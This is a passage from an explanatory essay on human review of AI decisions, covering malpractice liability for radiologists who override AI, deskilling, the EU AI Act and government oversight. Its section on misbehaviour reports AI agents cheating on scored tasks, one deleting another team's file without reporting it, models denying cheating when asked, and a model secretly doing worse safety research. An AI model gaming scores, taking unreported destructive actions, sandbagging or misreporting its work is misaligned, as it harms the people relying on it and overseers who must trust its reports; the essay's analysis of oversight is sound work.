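A reviewer gives an injured person someone to hold responsible. Under US malpractice law, physicians generally remain liable for negligence even when AI is involved, hospitals may share the liability in some cases, and AI vendors have limited exposure (AJMC, *FAQs About AI in Radiology*, 2026). If a hospital used an AI's diagnosis without a physician, a patient might struggle to show who was negligent.

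Legislators could solve this without requiring anyone to review each answer. They could make the hospital or the AI's developer liable, much as a carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes even though none of its employees was in the car. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA published a brief in November 2026 that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations.

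*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also called that month for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. This fits a little awkwardly with the AMA's insistence that doctors stay in the loop, because if the physician is there to take responsibility, a legal shield removes some of the reason for having one. The two positions are still compatible, since a physician could accept responsibility for their own judgment but not for a software defect they could not have seen.

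Keeping a reviewer can also make accountability worse. The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules let vendors and government agencies shift blame to the person operating the system. In medicine, Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). A reviewer who has a few minutes per case and did not choose the system may take the blame for a failure that the vendor or hospital was better placed to prevent.

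### How lawsuits could change overrides

Physicians who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. Bettelheim describes experiments, published in the journal NEJM AI, in which mock jurors judged cases against radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. One patient suffered irreversible brain damage from a bleed, and the other died of lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

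Jurors in such a case hear about the one override that went wrong, but not about the times the radiologist was right to dismiss the AI's warning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags nine of them along with 50 healthy scans. Only 9 of its 59 warnings, or about 15%, are right. A radiologist reviews the warnings and dismisses 40 of the false ones, but also one real bleed.

If fear of a lawsuit stops this radiologist from dismissing any warnings, one more patient with a bleed gets treatment and 40 more healthy patients get follow-up tests. That could be a good trade if the tests are cheap and safe, but the radiologist now has a reason to order them even if they aren't. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries about such "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

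According to AJMC, disagreeing with an AI that correctly detects a bleed or cancer can make a radiologist seem more liable, but jurors may be more forgiving when the AI has missed something or raised false alarms. Radiologists would therefore have more reason to accept the AI's warnings, but not the same reason to trust it when it says a scan is clear. On flagged scans, the fix rate and the break rate would both fall.

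A smaller share of jurors ruled against the physician when they were told how often the AI is wrong, possibly because they realised that many of its warnings are false. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could lower a physician's malpractice risk. This gives hospitals a legal reason to pay for a second look even if it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

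These results come from simulated trials, and there are few real precedents. Lawyers could also use expert witnesses to explain false alarms to a jury. Still, physicians may change their behaviour because they fear a lawsuit, whatever the courts decide.

### Keeping people in practice

An organisation that removes its reviewers may also lose the skills it needs if the AI fails. It would still need skilled people to test the next version. NOHARM, for example, needed 29 physicians to rate possible actions. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, describes a trend of "deskilling" in clinical judgment as hospitals adopt AI and links it to new malpractice risks.

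This is a good reason to keep people in practice, but a weaker one to have them review AI output. A physician who approves nearly every answer gets little practice at diagnosis, and one who reads the AI's answer first gets little practice at forming an opinion unaided. Physicians would probably learn more by working through some cases alone.

Such practice need not lower the quality of care where the AI is the better diagnostician. Suppose a radiologist handles 10,000 scans a year and the hospital asks them to read 500 without seeing the AI's answer. The hospital can still use the AI's answer for the patient, and later show the radiologist their own answer alongside the eventual diagnosis. The radiologist then spends time reading 5% of the scans instead of all of them. The hospital also learns how the radiologist and the AI compare on the same cases.

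Junior staff are a harder problem. A law firm that lets AI write all its memos can ask its experienced lawyers to write one now and then, but a new lawyer may need to write hundreds to become experienced. Neither reviewing good drafts nor writing an occasional memo is an obvious substitute for that practice, so the firm may have to give juniors work that the AI could do better and treat the added cost as a training expense.

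### Misbehaviour that scores miss

An AI agent can get a high score by cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens. It tests each model on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which the model cheats. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

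In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. If the score measured only free space, the agent would have done well.

Cheating can also distort the comparison between AI alone and reviewed AI. Suppose an automatic scorer passes 90 of an agent's 100 results but misses that eight of the 90 are cheats. A reviewer rejects all eight and mistakenly rejects two good results. The measured score drops from 90 to 80, so the reviewer seems to have done a lot of damage, but the number of good results has fallen only from 82 to 80.

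Asking the AI whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Poor work can be harder to recognise than cheating. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An average over many kinds of task could easily hide this, because the model might do well on everything else.

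### Whether a reviewer would notice

These failures are a good reason for somebody to watch AI systems, but a reviewer who can't detect them offers false assurance. A reviewer who checked only the free storage space would have approved the agent's work. To catch the deletion, they would have needed to read a record of the agent's actions and know that the other team still needed the file. Someone who reads one mediocre piece of safety research can't tell whether the problem was hard or the model did worse than it could have. A researcher who compares many similar tasks has a better chance.

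Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people cannot do the oversight required of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" and help to justify the use of faulty algorithms. For example, an agency might reject a system as too unreliable to use alone, but adopt it once an official is required to check its decisions.

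Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas the argument for removing the reviewer puts it on whoever wants to keep one.

Neely suggests that an organisation could gather some of this evidence by planting known errors among the AI's answers and measuring how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss all 20 planted errors in a small test, the organisation can be about 95% confident that they catch fewer than one in seven errors of that kind.

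A good result is harder to interpret. Reviewers may catch a planted wrong dose and still miss an agent that has tampered with its own test results, and nobody can plant a type of failure they haven't thought of. Reviewers who fail the test may also do better with more time or access to the agent's records, so an organisation should try that before concluding people can't do the job.

### What the rules require

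Some organisations may not be free to remove people. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not mention the opposite error of overriding correct answers.

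It also doesn't generally require a person to approve every answer. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. This seems to allow selective review or a team that monitors the system as a whole.

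The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

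*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider might clearly warn against over-reliance, but the warning would do little to help a physician whose hospital allows 30 seconds per case, which leaves no time to check.

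Political calls for human control often address a different problem from reviewing individual answers. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A hospital could meet that aim with a team that monitors its diagnostic system and can switch it off, even if no physician edits the system's answers.
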